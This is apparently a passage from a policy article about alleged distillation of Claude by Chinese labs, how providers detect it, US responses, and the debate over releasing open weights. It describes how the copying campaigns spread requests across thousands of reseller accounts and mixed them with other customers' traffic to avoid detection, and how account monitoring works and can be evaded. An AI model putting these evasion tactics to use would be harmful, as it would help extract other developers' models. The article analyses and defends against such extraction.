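Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

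None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a letter to members of a House committee, according to Defense One (2026).

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It has not published the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accused. Two developers, each with access to its own logs, have made similar complaints about DeepSeek, which strengthens that part of the case.

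It is harder to judge how much the copying helped. If an average answer had 1,000 word fragments, 16 million exchanges would yield 16 billion fragments. A large model trains on trillions, so the answers could not have replaced most of the training. They would have been most useful in its last stage, when a model learns to reason and use tools from a much smaller set of good examples. Anthropic's claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on such copying is plausible, but the number of exchanges is not enough to prove it.

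### What a provider can detect

A single request made to copy a model looks harmless. One of Anthropic's examples is a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which many paying customers might also want. The number of requests per account isn't conspicuous either. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, or seven or eight a day if spread over three months.

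A provider can detect the pattern by comparing accounts. Anthropic looks for thousands of variations on the same prompt, a narrow focus on skills that are valuable for training, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. This is a form of account monitoring and has the same weaknesses. A patient rival can make its requests harder to detect by spreading them over more resellers, and banning its accounts doesn't recover the answers it has already collected.

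Providers can also make their models' answers less useful for training other models. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that in October Anthropic stopped letting users edit a conversation's history, which limits one way of extracting the model's reasoning.

There is some evidence that safeguards against distillation work. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.ai missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because these safeguards had improved. The report relies on one anonymous source familiar with the matter, and Z.ai did not immediately comment. The company still released GLM-5.4 that month by improving an existing model.

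### Washington's response

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess copying campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

In a memo the next day, the White House accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. It named no company but promised to work with American companies to identify the activity, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the American campaign as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

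An interagency panel approved a stronger measure, adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Zhou found in mid-October that the US government had still not listed any company over distillation.

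The November rule on foreign data centres may do more. According to The Business Times' sources, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. That delay would widen the gap between open and closed models whether or not Moonshot had copied anything.

### Should anyone publish the strongest models?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access to weights can undermine safety, because people who can't get a model openly may turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools or unsupervised providers. Countries without large data centres would also become more dependent on foreign companies. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips needed for AI.

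He prefers controls in the hardware, such as chips that prove what they are running, under an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also points out that retraining can weaken closed models when their developers let customers do it. But a developer that offers retraining on its own servers can inspect the data and cancel the customer's access.

Timing is the bigger difficulty, because hardware checks can't yet constrain a capable state and chips already in use would run a published model without such checks. Governments could develop these checks while developers hold back the most dangerous weights.

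*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a middle course between open and closed release. A developer would release a model more widely as evidence of its safety grew, and would publish the weights only when it could show that it had dealt with the risks. As one intermediate step, the developer could offer verified downloads, giving the weights only to people and organisations it had checked, under agreed terms.

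If developers let only verified recipients download a model's weights, universities could study its internals without the weights being released to everyone. But one careless or dishonest recipient can leak the weights permanently. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and someone posted the weights online within about a week. Licence terms don't solve this. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licences banned military use, yet Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models. Verified downloads make sense for models whose leak would be tolerable.

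Henry Papadatos of the research organisation SaferAI says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", as quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, replies that open models help defenders too. His company used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Papadatos answers that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

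Delangue's example is a good reason to publish models at GLM-5.2's level. But it is a weaker reason to publish one that can break into a hardened network, because vetted access can give defenders that ability without giving it to every attacker. Wrongly withholding a model is also easier to correct than wrongly publishing one, since the developer can still publish it later.

If another company publishes an equally capable model a few months later, holding one back only delays access to its capabilities, and American rules can't stop a Chinese company from publishing. So far, the White House's testing framework reportedly doesn't cover open models. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, so that users who need open weights have an alternative to Chinese ones. This could improve safeguards in ordinary use, though it would not remove any Chinese model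 from circulation.

Beijing has more influence over what happens next. In July, Xi Jinping called for AI to be open as well as secure and controllable, and Webster concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. Analysts cited in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) warned that tighter rules could come soon.

The launch of Kimi K3 is a practical starting point for such rules. Moonshot opened the hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their test results on 23 July, while Moonshot could still have held the weights back. Moonshot later released them under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A government could require a longer interval between opening a hosted service and publishing the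 weights, and give its testers the power to stop publication, which neither institute had.
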